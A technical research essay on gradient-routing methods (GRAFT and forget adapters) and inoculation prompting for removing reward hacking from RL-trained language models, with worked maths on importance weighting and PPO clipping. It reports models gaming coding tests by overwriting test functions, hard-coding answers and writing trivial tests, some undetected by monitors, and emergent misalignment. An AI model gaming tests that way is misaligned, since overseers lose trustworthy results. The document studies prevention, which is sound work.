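LeetCode problems suit the 8B model because they also involve Python but offer no way to hack. For the toy tasks, Ward and colleagues had trouble finding an anchor task that was meaningfully different from the target but similar enough for such a weak model to transfer what it learned, so they used the target task itself with an added penalty.

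In the supervised experiment, they did not filter the anchor data, because they argue that a little misbehaviour is tolerable when the transcripts are fixed. In reinforcement learning, the ablated model generates its own anchor rollouts, so a hack that training reinforces will appear more often in later batches and can be reinforced again.

The ratios in the table understate how much the retain adapter learns from anchor data, because flagged rollouts in the main steps aren't used to train it. If the full model used a detectable hack on every toy prompt with a loophole, the retain adapter would train on 256 main rollouts and 128 anchor rollouts, so a third of its training examples would come from the ablated model.

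### GRAFT without anchor updates

On Countdown-Code, anchor updates made no significant difference. The ablated model solved 77.8% of problems and hacked on 0.4% of rollouts without them (three seeds), and solved 79.2% and hacked on 1.6% with them (eight seeds).

The toy environments gave a very different result. Without anchor updates, performance on the honest task fell to near zero in two of the six environments and below the base model's in a third. Hacking stayed low on average, but that is of little value when the model can hardly do the task.

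This may happen because the full model's output depends on the sum of the two adapters' contributions, $g_R(x) + g_F(x)$. If the task needs a total correction of 2, the adapters might contribute 1 and 1, or 3 and −1. The full model behaves identically in both cases, so the main steps don't directly favour either split. Deleting the forget adapter then leaves a correction of 1 or 3 instead of 2. An anchor update corrects this because it computes the loss from the retain adapter's contribution alone.

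It is less clear why Qwen3-8B avoided the problem. Ward and colleagues suspect that anchoring would become critical with longer training. This fits the difference in training length, since the toy runs lasted 500 to 2,000 steps and the 8B model trained for only 200. The 8B model could also solve 60% of the problems before reinforcement learning, so it probably depended less on either adapter.

The anchor updates don't seem to have taught the 8B model much about LeetCode either, and in this experiment they seem to have acted mainly as a safeguard. On a version of the LeetCode problems laid out like Countdown-Code, GRAFT's ablated model scored 31.3%, compared with 28.7% for the base model and 46.4% for a model trained only on the anchor task.

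### Anchors without a penalty

In the standard toy experiments, the penalty in the anchor updates makes it harder to tell whether routing caused the low hack rates. When the anchor updates instead used only prompts without a loophole, they put no direct pressure on the ablated model to avoid hacking. It still ended up with no hacking, even with 16 main rollouts for every anchor rollout. Models trained with a reward penalty kept hacking in five of the six environments, even when half of their samples came from prompts without a loophole.

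This is good evidence that GRAFT can remove hacking without a penalty in the anchor updates, but weaker evidence that the main steps taught the honest task. Training on the loophole-free prompts alone often gave better honest performance than GRAFT, so Ward and colleagues could not rule out that the anchor rollouts caused GRAFT's gains. However, GRAFT needed fewer anchor rollouts to reach its final level.

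In the standard version, the monitor also misses some hacks in the anchor rollouts, so those hacks keep their full reward and the ablated model trains on them directly. The ablated model mostly didn't learn these undetected hacks, even though it trained on 128 anchor rollouts per step and the penalised models did eventually learn them. Perhaps the main steps kept those hacks so rare in the ablated model's own rollouts that there was little to reinforce, but nobody has tested this.

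The toy results also differ by the share of rollouts sampled from the ablated model, which is the version that will be deployed. When it generates none of the rollouts, it sometimes loses the ability to do the task. When it generates a fifth, it usually improves on the task and rarely hacks. When it generates all of them, which is roughly the penalty baseline, it learns the hacks that the monitor misses. A minority share looks best, but this comparison has only three points, and the best share presumably depends on how good the monitor is.

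A developer with a real task may struggle to find anchor data without loopholes. Ward and colleagues suggest using easier tasks, where the developer may be able to verify that no hack exists. The ablated model would then train on the tasks the developer can check, and the full model would train on the rest.

### The same idea in pretraining

Earlier gradient routing methods also train the network in its deployed configuration part of the time. When text is reliably free of the unwanted subject, Shilov and colleagues' Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM) sets the forget parameters to zero in the forward pass, so the rest of the network has to predict the text alone. SGTM did this for 25% of the English stories in an experiment that removed Spanish, and for 10% of the articles on other subjects in one that removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. The remaining text passed through the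 whole network. The text processed without the forget parameters has the same role as GRAFT's LeetCode problems.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this training a network needs. Their method, GRAM, gives the network a large core and a small removable module for each restricted subject, such as virology. On general text, the core runs either alone or with one randomly chosen module. They varied how often the core ran alone on a dataset of children's stories and scored each result by the fraction of ordinary training compute that would reach the same loss.

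| Share of general batches in which the core runs alone | Score of the core alone on general text |
|---|---|
| All | 0.98 |
| 20–60% | About 0.93 |
| None | 0.79 |

A core that never trained alone came to depend on the modules. Training it alone in only a fifth of the batches recovered most of the loss, which fits GRAFT's use of a minority share.

More practice alone also made removal slightly less effective. The score on removed subjects, where lower is better, was 0.77 when the core always trained alone on general text and 0.71 when it never did. Some of that difference may reflect a weaker core. In their larger experiment on subjects such as virology and cybersecurity, Roland and colleagues ran the core alone in 80% of the general batches, a much larger share than in GRAFT.

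They also tested training with half of the text unlabelled. GRAM passes unlabelled text through the core and all the modules together. Filtering trains an ordinary network on it, which is similar to updating only the ablated model. The score on removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering, while the score on general text was only slightly lower with GRAM (0.96 compared with 0.99). This supports keeping the removable module on when training on data that may contain something unwanted. However, as in the Spanish experiment, the labels were missing at random.

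These pretraining experiments used only text that existed before training began, so they provide evidence about which configuration to update but not about which one should generate the rollouts.

### The missing head-to-head test

Ward and colleagues report no run that changes only the rollout policy, and none has turned up elsewhere. Every available comparison also changes something else. Removing the anchor updates eliminates the ablated model's rollouts, but it also eliminates the updates computed through that model and, for Qwen3-8B, an entire task. Switching from GRAFT to filtering changes which policy generates the rollouts and also takes the forget adapter out of the loss.

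A direct test would compare two sets of runs that differ only in whether the full model or the ablated model generates the main rollouts. Both sets would use the same task, monitor, routing and anchor updates, and would compute every main update through the full model. The experimenters would count flagged and undetected hacks in the rollouts throughout training, then measure hacking and honest performance after deleting the forget adapter.

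If the ablated model's rollouts gave worse results, the reason might be that they contained too few flagged hacks for the forget adapter to learn from. Further runs could test this by adding a fixed number of flagged hacks from the full model to the ablated model's batches. The toy environments would be a good place to start because they need little compute. Each run in Ward and colleagues took between 1 and 2.5 hours, and a single H200 GPU could handle six runs at once.

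## Sampling from one model and updating the other

A developer can also generate the rollouts with one version of the model and compute the update through the other. The more attractive option is to sample from the ablated model and update through the full model. Honest attempts should then be more common in the rollouts, and the forget adapter is still on during the update, so it can learn from the hacks that do appear. Nobody seems to have tested this with a removable adapter in reinforcement learning. The closest evidence comes from prompts that request misbehaviour, which a developer can also include or leave out when sampling or when updating.

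### Inoculation with someone else's rollouts

Inoculation is one reason to expect this combination to work. If the full model already gives a hack high probability, reinforcing the hack changes the model little. But GRPO also learns from the other rollouts in the group, and a short calculation shows that learning from them can cancel the benefit.

Suppose the ablated model faces a single decision. It hacks on 10% of rollouts, earning a reward of 1, and fails on the rest, earning 0. Subtracting the mean reward gives advantages of +0.9 for hacking and −0.1 for failing. The table shows the average push per rollout on the updated model's score for the hack.

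| Source of the push | Update through the full model (95% likely to hack) | Update through the ablated model (10% likely to hack) |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks | 0.0045 | 0.081 |
| Failures | 0.0855 | 0.009 |
| **Total** | **0.09** | **0.09** |

Updating through the full model makes the push towards the hack from hacking rollouts 18 times smaller, as expected from inoculation. But failed rollouts are unlikely under the full model, and training it away from them also moves it towards the hack. The increase in this second effect exactly offsets the decrease in the first, so the total push towards the hack is unchanged.

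This holds for any single decision. Let $s_a$ be the share of rollouts that show behaviour $a$, $A_a$ the advantage of that behaviour, $u_a$ its probability under the updated policy, and $z_h$ the score of the hack. Then

$$\sum_a s_a A_a \frac{\partial \log u_a}{\partial z_h} = s_h A_h - u_h \sum_a s_a A_a = s_h A_h$$

The last step follows because the advantages in a group average to zero. GRAFT's baseline also makes the advantages of the unflagged rollouts average to zero, so the same result applies to the retain adapter and undetected hacks.

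Most inoculation experiments use supervised training, where this cancellation doesn't happen. Every example has the same positive weight, so the push is $s_h - u_h$. It shrinks as the full model becomes more likely to hack, and turns negative once hacks are more common in the full model's outputs than in the data.

The cancellation is exact only at the first decision in a rollout, and a real rollout has many. After an opening that usually leads to a successful hack, most advantages are positive, and a full model that gives the next steps high probability produces smaller updates. The calculation also leaves out importance weights. Still, it suggests that keeping the forget adapter on may do little to reduce the total update towards an undetected hack. If so, the benefit would depend on how the update is divided between the two adapters.

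### Using the prompt for both sampling and updating

In on-policy reinforcement learning, inoculation prompting uses the inoculation prompt both to generate the rollouts and to compute the update. Similarly, GRAFT's main steps keep the forget adapter on throughout.

The best-known test is by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns a narrow misbehaviour, such as cheating on coding tests, also starts to misbehave in unrelated ways. Riché and colleagues report that inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90%. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), Anthropic's risk reports describe using the technique to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

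However, *Vili Kohonen's Shortform* notes that MacDiarmid and colleagues' models still hacked almost 50% of the time when the test prompt told them not to. They also learned to hack sooner, because the inoculation prompt steered exploration towards hacks.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a similar split between hacking and its wider effects. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests and hints about how to get past them. Models trained with a prompt that described hacking as acceptable still learned to hack, but they scored about the same on tests of broader misalignment as models that had never learned to hack. Jose and Stastny note that another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit.

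Removing the module is meant to eliminate both the hacking and its wider effects, so the experiments that measure hacking after removing the prompt are more relevant. Their results vary a lot. In *Steering RL Training*, Qwen3-4B could pass LeetCode problems by overwriting the test function, and it hacked on 79% of test problems after ordinary training. With inoculation prompting, the hack rate stayed low in some runs, but in others the model learned the hack almost completely. The most protective prompt described the loophole explicitly, but it also reduced coding performance the most. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports partial and inconsistent suppression of hacking in another coding experiment.

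Inoculation prompting gave better results on Countdown-Code, where Khalifa and colleagues almost eliminated hacking. But hacking spread to other tasks in Ward and colleagues' inoculated model. On LeetCode problems with a similar layout, the model hard-coded the expected answers on 23% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for the base model and 7.6% for GRAFT's ablated model. The 23% is an average over three runs that differed widely.

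### Adding the prompt only for the update

Recontextualization adds the inoculation prompt only for the update, which is meant to keep the protection without steering exploration towards hacks. The sampling prompt can be neutral or can discourage hacking. Kohonen argues for a prompt that discourages hacking, and says that such prompts often suppressed it completely in the recontextualization experiments, though the samples were small.

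Alex Mallen, a co-author of the inoculation paper by Wichers and colleagues, has argued that recontextualization may lose some of the protection. He starts from an apparent conflict in the evidence. General inoculation prompts seemed to work in Anthropic's on-policy training, but in the paper's supervised experiments, prompts had to describe the misbehaviour quite specifically to work.

Mallen's explanation is that the prompt has to account for the behaviour in the data. If a transcript shows a model insulting a user, adding a request to hack the test cases does not explain the insult, so training may still teach the model to insult people. In on-policy training, the prompt is present when the model hacks, so if the model would otherwise have behaved well, the prompt probably caused the hack. Reinforcing the hack then plausibly strengthens the link between them, and removing the prompt breaks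 it.

With recontextualization, the model found the hack without the prompt, so there is less reason to expect the update to tie the hack to the prompt. The hack may therefore remain when the prompt is removed.

Ariana Azarbal, who worked on both methods, asked what mechanism could cause this. Without importance weights, which she and her colleagues advised against using, the update depends only on the rollout's text and the prompt used for the update. A hack with the same text therefore produces the same update, whichever prompt it was sampled with.

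Mallen agreed, and replied that the text would probably differ. Suppose the model usually hacks in way A with the inoculation prompt, and in way B without it. On-policy training reinforces A under a prompt that already makes A more likely, so strengthening the prompt's influence is an easy way to fit the data. Recontextualization reinforces B under the same prompt, which does little to produce B, so the update is more likely to change the model's behaviour in general.

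This answer makes the argument testable. If the model hacks the same way with and without the prompt, changing the sampling prompt should have little effect on how it learns the hack. Nobody appears to have run this test.

The conflict that Mallen set out to explain may also be smaller than it looks. In on-policy training, general prompts mainly reduced broader misalignment, whereas Wichers and colleagues measured the trained behaviour itself. When *Steering RL Training* measured the trained behaviour in on-policy training, a prompt describing the loophole gave the best protection there too.

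According to another reply in the same discussion, a model that hacks after being told not to may write reasoning that acknowledges the rule and then breaks it. Reinforcing that reasoning could do more damage than reinforcing a hack that the prompt had allowed, even if the final code is identical. Recontextualization seems to have had positive effects so far, according to the same reply.

*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues more broadly that reinforcement learning explores reasons for acting as well as actions. It also concedes that no existing result cleanly separates the effect of exploration from that of inoculation.

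### From prompts to adapters

Mallen's argument applies fairly directly to adapters. Suppose GRAFT's forget adapter has learned to write trivial tests (behaviour A), while the ablated model, when it hacks at all, removes the number check (behaviour B).

The model adds the two adapters' outputs together, so both adapters receive the same error signal at each token. Under plain gradient descent, each adapter's output weights move in proportion to the size of its hidden activations, and the resulting change in its output is proportional to the square of that size. The retain adapter therefore accounts for half of the combined change if the two adapters' activations are equal in size, and a fifth if the forget adapter's are twice as large.

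A rollout that resembles what the forget adapter already produces should therefore change the retain adapter less. Azarbal's point also applies here, since the activations depend on the text, not on which version of the model generated it. Sampling from the ablated model would make the split worse only if its undetected hacks activate the forget adapter less than the full model's do. In practice, Adam and the adapters' other weights would complicate these proportions.

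The parallel with prompts breaks down in several places:

- **The monitor.** GRAFT sends flagged hacks only to the forget adapter, whichever model generated them. Mallen's concern therefore applies only to undetected hacks, whereas recontextualization relies on the prompt to account for all of them.
- **Learning during training.** A prompt's wording is fixed, but the forget adapter can learn behaviour B if the monitor catches enough examples. The difficulty is that the ablated model may produce very few.
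- **Instructions.** The ablated model has not been told to avoid hacking, so its hacks need not involve reasoning about breaking a rule. The concern about reasoning is weaker here, though the retain adapter could still learn to look for loopholes.
- **Removal.** Riché and colleagues found that after inoculation prompting, test prompts that resembled or even negated the original one could bring the misbehaviour back. A user can't type a deleted adapter into a prompt.

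Another weakness of inoculation prompts may also apply to adapters. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* found that even an arbitrary fixed prompt can act as a trigger, so the model shows what it learned only when the prompt is present. Desired skills can also become tied to the prompt, which makes inoculation look more selective than it is. Rephrasing the prompt during training reduced the effect.

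An honest skill could similarly come to depend on the forget adapter if every update uses the full model. Performance fell in GRAFT's toy runs without anchor updates, which is consistent with this. Sampling rollouts from the ablated model would not fix the problem by itself, because the retain adapter would still learn only alongside the forget adapter. A developer who chose this combination would probably also need some updates through the ablated model.

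### Inoculation adapters

The inoculation adapters of Riché and colleagues are the most similar existing method to a forget adapter, but they learn the unwanted behaviour before the main training and stay frozen during it. Their training examples can come from an unrelated task.

Riché and colleagues tested the method in nine supervised experiments, on data that showed a wanted and an unwanted trait together. In one, the wanted trait was giving advice in French and the unwanted trait was broad misalignment. Averaged over the nine experiments, the basic method suppressed the unwanted trait more strongly than inoculation prompting but retained less of the wanted one. Versions with gates, which learn when to weaken the frozen adapter, kept more of the wanted trait but suppressed the unwanted one less. The uncertainty was large, and three of the nine experiments used traits chosen because prompts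 elicit them poorly.

In a single experiment, one of the developers also tried letting the inoculation adapter keep learning slowly instead of freezing it. Suppression barely improved, and the model lost a significant part of the wanted trait. GRAFT's forget adapter also keeps learning and may have the same problem, although GRAFT routes flagged rollouts to it and also trains the ablated model directly.

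The developers say that no one has studied how inoculation adapters affect reinforcement learning. They expect the adapters to distort exploration, as inoculation prompts do, because both are active while the model generates its rollouts. Detaching the adapter for sampling and attaching it for the update, which is the adapter version of recontextualization, would avoid this distortion. But Mallen's objection would then apply quite strongly, because the frozen adapter may have learned its hacks from an unrelated task and could not adjust to the different ones that the main model finds.

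### When adapters separate sources instead of behaviour

Mixing rollouts from two models in one batch creates another problem, because the text may reveal which model wrote it. This happened by accident in the blog experiment with deployed and quarantine adapters, which trained Qwen3-4B in the same LeetCode environment as *Steering RL Training*. To save time, the author added about four hacks from another source to each batch of roughly 28 of the model's own rollouts for the first 30 steps. None of the added rollouts were honest solutions.

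The experiment used a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal activity, to decide which rollouts should update the quarantine adapter. The author made the vector by comparing the model's activity on pairs of hacked and honest solutions, and made a placebo vector from texts about vampires and werewolves.

| Direction used for routing | Hack rate after removing the quarantine adapter |
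|---|---|
| Hacked against honest solutions | 0.000 |
| Vampires against werewolves | 0.000 |
| Random | 0.094 |
| No routing | 0.323 |

A direction unrelated to hacking should not work as well as one built from hacks. The author concluded that routing had separated the injected rollouts from the model's own. Because all the injected rollouts were hacks, that separation was enough to remove the hacking.

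None of the vectors could identify hacks reliably when tested on rollouts that all came from the model itself. Giving the two adapters contrasting starting values instead did somewhat better without injected rollouts. Removing the quarantine adapter reduced hacking from 0.529 to 0.195.

GRAFT's monitor checks for particular hacks, so it would not confuse sources in this way. But if nearly all the correctly flagged hacks came from the full model and the honest attempts came from the ablated model, the forget adapter might still learn features of the full model's writing instead of features of hacking. An undetected hack written by the ablated model would lack those features, so the retain adapter would learn more of the hack.

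In the follow-up test suggested above, experimenters add flagged hacks from the full model to batches from the ablated model. They would therefore also need to add honest attempts from the full model, so that a sample's source did not reveal its label. The blog post recommends the same precaution.

### Full-model rollouts and ablated-model updates

The opposite combination generates rollouts with the forget adapter on and computes the update with it off. Without masking, hacks found with the adapter's help would train the deployed parameters directly, and the adapter could not absorb any of the update.

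Robotics researchers deliberately use a similar arrangement. *Prompt Driven Exploration* (2026) trains robot-control models that follow written instructions. Early in training, the standard instruction rarely leads to success, so most rollouts come from alternative prompts that work better. For some of the models, the update uses the probability of the robot's actions under the standard instruction as well as under the prompt that produced them. This teaches the model to repeat the successful behaviour without the helpful prompt. As success under the standard instruction improves, more rollouts come from that instruction.

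The method works because developers want to keep whatever the helper finds. When the helper is a forget adapter, they want to delete most of what it finds, so training the ablated model on the adapter's successful rollouts would copy the hacks into the part of the model they keep.

Masking flagged rollouts would keep the detected hacks from training the retain adapter, but undetected hacks would still train it. The forget adapter would not share those updates, although it does in GRAFT's main steps. It would also need separate updates through the full model to learn from the flagged hacks.

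Even a perfect monitor might not make this safe. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* describes a supervised experiment that used a prompt instead of the adapter. The researchers generated solutions with GPT-4o-mini under a prompt that encouraged hacking, removed every solution that hacked, and trained the model on the rest without the prompt. The model then hacked more often than before. They call this re-contextualized training, but it removes the prompt for the update, whereas recontextualization adds one.

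The remaining solutions were honest, but some of the reasoning still showed the prompt's influence. Half of the reasoning traces mentioned a test case, and about a third included a stated intention to pass the tests. The researchers checked many of the 146 examples by hand and removed two or three hacks that the automated judge had missed, so mislabelled examples probably don't explain the result.

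Part of the effect may come from patterns that no reader would notice. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) studies a model that is prompted with a preference, such as a love of cats, and then writes sequences of numbers. Training the same model on those numbers without the prompt can pass on the preference, even after a filter has removed any visible reference to it. The full and ablated models are also the same network apart from one adapter, so the full model's honest rollouts could similarly carry traces of the forget adapter.

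In the hacking experiment, training on honest rollouts from a hacking model increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which hacked often to begin with. In every model tested, though, training without the prompt led to more hacking than training with it. If this carries over to adapters, a developer who trains on the full model's honest rollouts should keep the forget adapter on during the update. The experiment used supervised training on a small fixed dataset, so it is a limited guide to reinforcement learning, where the effects of filtering rollouts are less clear.

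## Correcting for the mismatch between the two policies

When a developer samples from one version of the model and updates the other, the rollouts don't reflect what the updated version would do. The standard correction is importance weighting, which counts a rollout more if the updated policy was likelier to produce it than the rollout policy was, and less if it was less likely. This works when the two policies are similar, but a forget adapter that has learned to hack can make them very different. Even a perfect correction would remove the reason for choosing a different rollout policy.

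### The importance weight

Let $\mu$ be the rollout policy and $\pi$ the updated policy. On-policy training averages over rollouts from $\pi$. Multiplying and dividing each term by $\mu(\tau)$ turns this into an average over rollouts from $\mu$:

$$\sum_\tau \pi(\tau)\,A(\tau)\,\nabla\log\pi(\tau) = \sum_\tau \mu(\tau)\,\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\mu(\tau)}\,A(\tau)\,\nabla\log\pi(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu}\big[w(\tau)\,A(\tau)\,\nabla\log\pi(\tau)\big]$$

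The importance weight $w(\tau)$ is the ratio $\pi(\tau)/\mu(\tau)$. A model writes one token at a time, so this is the product of one ratio per token. Li (2025), in *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl*, a guide to a widely used training library, stresses that the update must treat the weight as a constant. Otherwise the update would also differentiate the weight, which would add a term that is not part of the policy gradient.

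The derivation requires overlap, meaning that $\mu$ must give some probability to every rollout that $\pi$ could produce.

With exact weights, the expected update is the same as if the updated policy had generated its own rollouts. Weighted rollouts from the full model therefore train the ablated model as if it had generated them itself, including on any undetected hacks it would have found. Similarly, weighted rollouts from the ablated model reproduce GRAFT's main steps, because the weights make honest rollouts count less and hacks count more until the mix matches the full model's. A developer who samples from the ablated model to get more honest attempts therefore has to leave some of the mismatch uncorrected, as recontextualization does.

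### Honest rollouts that nobody sampled

In the simplest case, the full model hacks with probability $h$ and otherwise behaves exactly like the ablated model, which never hacks. An honest rollout then has probability $\pi(\tau)$ under the ablated model and $(1-h)\,\pi(\tau)$ under the full model. If the full model samples and the ablated model learns, the weights are

$$w(\text{honest}) = \frac{1}{1-h}, \qquad w(\text{hack}) = 0$$

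The effective sample size measures how many equally weighted rollouts would be about as informative as the weighted batch. For $N$ rollouts it is

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Here the effective sample size equals the number of honest rollouts, about $(1-h)N$. A batch of 1,024 has an effective size of about 635 at a hack rate of 38%, the highest rate of trivial tests in GRAFT's full model on Countdown-Code. At 99%, the effective size is about 10, and each honest rollout gets a weight of 100. Weighting can't add honest rollouts that were never sampled, so if those ten all fail, the batch contains no honest success to learn from.

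It does suggest a sensible baseline. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, derive the baseline that minimises the variance of a weighted update:

$$b^\star = \frac{\sum_i w_i^2\,\lVert g_i\rVert^2\,r_i}{\sum_i w_i^2\,\lVert g_i\rVert^2}$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of rollout $i$'s log-probability and $r_i$ is its reward. In the simplest case, hacks have zero weight and drop out. If the gradients are about equal in size, what remains is the mean reward of the honest rollouts, which is also GRAFT's baseline when the monitor catches every hack.

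Now suppose the ablated model samples and the full model learns. Every rollout is honest and has weight $1-h$. Because the weights are all equal, the effective sample size is the whole batch, even though the batch contains none of the hacks that make up a share $h$ of the full model's behaviour. The problem can be detected from the average weight, which should be close to 1 but is only $1-h$.

If the ablated model hacks on 1% of rollouts and the full model on 50%, the two policies overlap poorly. A hack gets a weight of 50 and an honest rollout about 0.5. A batch of 1,024 rollouts then contains about ten hacks, which carry half the total weight, and the batch's effective sample size is about 41. Roughly 85% of groups of 16 rollouts contain no hack.

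### A measured case of poor overlap

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, used importance weights to estimate how often a model would produce exploits while they were still too rare to sample easily. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of GPT-OSS-20b on coding exploits and collected its reasoning. They gave the opening words of that reasoning to the model under study and let it continue. They then weighted each successful exploit by the probability of the opening under the studied model divided by its probability under the copy. The studied model was learning to exploit from a separate set of examples, so they could compare the estimates with measured rates as exploits became common.

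| Checkpoint | Weighted estimate of exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |
| 228 | 110% | 61% |

At checkpoints 1 and 15 the estimates were about 100,000 times too low. Later they exceeded 100%, which is impossible for a probability but can happen when a few large weights dominate an average. The trend in the estimates still helped predict which exploits would become common, although the test mostly involved distinguishing a model trained on exploits from models that weren't.

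The early failure came from a difference in how the two models hacked. The copy tended to discuss the exploit in its reasoning from the start. But at checkpoint 15, 62.5% of the studied model's 56 exploits looked like accidents, with no exploit-related words in the reasoning. That share fell to 17% by checkpoint 44. The copy therefore almost never produced the openings that most often led the studied model to an exploit.

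The copy resembles GRAFT's full model, and the studied model at an early checkpoint resembles the ablated one. If the full model hacks deliberately and the ablated model hacks by accident, a developer will learn little about the ablated model's hacks from weighted rollouts of the full model. EleutherAI also had an easier problem than a developer who has to correct whole rollouts, because some of its openings were only five words long.

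Sharing parameters increases the overlap between two policies. Five-word openings from the related copy had an average log-probability of −15.8 under the studied model, compared with −44.5 for openings from a model of a different family. The full and ablated models should therefore overlap more than two unrelated models, but this doesn't make the overlap large enough to correct for the mismatch.

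### Small differences in long rollouts

The weights can also fail when no single token differs much. Suppose the log of each token's ratio is independent and normally distributed, with mean −0.005 and variance 0.01. A typical token is then about 10% more or less likely under one model than the other. Over $T$ tokens, the log of the weight has mean $-0.005T$ and variance $0.01T$, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}[w] = 1, \qquad \mathbb{E}[w^2] = e^{0.01T}, \qquad \frac{\mathrm{ESS}}{N} \approx \frac{(\mathbb{E}[w])^2}{\mathbb{E}[w^2]} = e^{-0.01T}$$

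The effective fraction of rollouts is about 37% at 100 tokens and 0.005% at 1,000. At 1,000 tokens, it would take about 22,000 rollouts to get as much information as one rollout without the mismatch. In a batch of 1,024, a single rollout would often dominate the update.

This is a special case of a general result in *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)* (Mohajer Hamidi, Behdin and colleagues, 2026). The variance of the weights is $e^{D_2}-1$, where $D_2$ is the order-two Rényi divergence, a measure of the distance between the two policies. In the example, $D_2$ grows by 0.01 per token.

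Huang and colleagues saw the effect when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics with rollouts up to ten updates old and capped each rollout's weight at 8. The effective sample size declined and then collapsed, the model moved sharply away from the rollout policy, and its accuracy fell.

The gap an adapter creates between the two policies is probably distributed differently across tokens than in this calculation. Much of it may lie in a few tokens, such as the one where the model starts rewriting the test. If the rest of the text were equally likely under both policies, length would not matter and the simplest case would be a fair guide. But GRAFT's forget adapter also learns from every unflagged rollout, so it should shift the probabilities of ordinary reasoning too. Both the gap at those few tokens and the length of the rollout would then matter.

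### Clipping at the decisive token

GRPO does not apply the full weight. For each token it computes the ratio $\rho$ of the token's probability under the updated policy to its recorded old probability, and uses the loss

$$-\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{lo}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{hi}})\,A\big)$$

Ward and colleagues use a clipping range of 0.8 to 1.28 in their Qwen3-8B runs. Clipping is meant to stop an update once it has moved a token's probability far enough. This works when $\rho$ starts near 1, as it does in GRAFT.

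If the full model instead generates the rollout and the ablated model learns, an honest token, such as the one that starts filling in the expression, might have probability 0.1 under the full model and 0.9 under the ablated model. Then $\rho$ is 9 before any update. When the advantage is positive, the loss uses the clipped value, $1.28A$, which is constant, so the gradient is zero. When the advantage is negative, the loss uses the unclipped value, $9A$, and the gradient is nine times as large as it would be at $\rho = 1$.

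The next table gives the gradient multiplier in both directions, with a hack token that has the opposite probabilities.

| Rollouts → update | Token | Ratio | Positive advantage | Negative advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full → ablated | Honest | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Full → ablated | Hack | 1/9 | 1/9 | 0 |
| Ablated → full | Honest | 1/9 | 1/9 | 0 |
| Ablated → full | Hack | 9 | 0 | 9 |

When the full model samples, clipping stops an honest success from reinforcing the choice to be honest, but an honest failure still discourages that choice, nine times as strongly. In the earlier group of eight, GRAFT's baseline gave one honest success +1.54 and two honest failures −0.77 each, for a total of zero. If all three contain this honest token, then after clipping the contributions become 0 for the success and about −6.9 for each failure, so the ablated model would learn to avoid honest work because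 some of it failed.

When the ablated model samples, clipping keeps successful hacks from being reinforced at the decisive token, and failed hacks push the full model strongly away from hacking. Because flagged hacks are the forget adapter's training data, these updates would tend to make the adapter unlearn the behaviour it is supposed to hold. Honest successes would also count for only a ninth as much at the honest token.

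### Recomputed probabilities and decoupled PPO

Training software often recomputes the old probabilities with the model being trained instead of using those recorded during sampling. If the full model generated the rollouts and the software recomputes their probabilities with the ablated model, every ratio starts at 1. Clipping then works normally, but the ratios no longer correct for the mismatch between the two models. In the simplest case, hacks get a weight of 1 instead of the correct weight of 0, so before any masking, a share $h$ of the ablated model's training examples shows behaviour it would never produce.

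Li lists this as a common implementation mistake. In ordinary training it may do little harm. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy*, trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics with every weight set to 1, and it scored 47.3% on average, compared with 49.1% for standard GRPO. Yet much smaller mismatches between the policies can destabilise training. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) finds that the differences that arise when separate software generates the rollouts and computes the updates can be enough to do this. Recomputing the probabilities doesn't fully remove the problem.

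Decoupled PPO handles the two gaps separately. It introduces a third policy, $\pi_{\text{prox}}$, which is a frozen copy of the updated policy from the start of the training step. The loss for each token is

$$-\,\frac{\pi_{\text{prox}}}{\mu}\,\min\big(rA,\ \mathrm{clip}(r)\,A\big), \qquad r = \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{prox}}}$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy as it changes. The fraction in front corrects for who wrote the rollout, and clipping limits only the change made during the step.

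This suits the gap an adapter creates well. The honest token in the example gets a fixed weight of 9, while $r$ starts at 1, so successes and failures both count nine times as much and stay in balance. It requires an extra pass over the rollouts to compute the probabilities. The fixed weights still vary as much as before, so developers usually cap them. The study of software mismatch found that carefully chosen combinations of existing corrections came close to a run with no mismatch, but nobody seems to have tried them on a gap as large as an adapter's.

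### Weighting rollouts, tokens or prefixes

A developer must also decide how to combine the token ratios. Suppose the full model writes a 1,000-token hack whose text is equally likely under both models except at one token, where it starts rewriting the test. That token has probability 0.9 under the full model and 0.1 under the ablated model. The ablated model then learns from the rollout with these weights:

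| Method | Before the decision | At the decision | After the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence-level | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Token-level | 1 | 0.11 | 1 |
| Cumulative | 1 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Geometric mean | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

**Sequence-level weights** multiply all the ratios together. They are unbiased, but they have the variance problem described above.

**Token-level weights** use each token's own ratio. Their variance is much lower, but Li puts their bias on the order of $T^2\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the largest difference between the policies at any token. They work badly when the adapter mainly changes one decision, such as whether to write a trivial test. The ablated model would train at full strength on the text of the test, however unlikely it was to start writing one.

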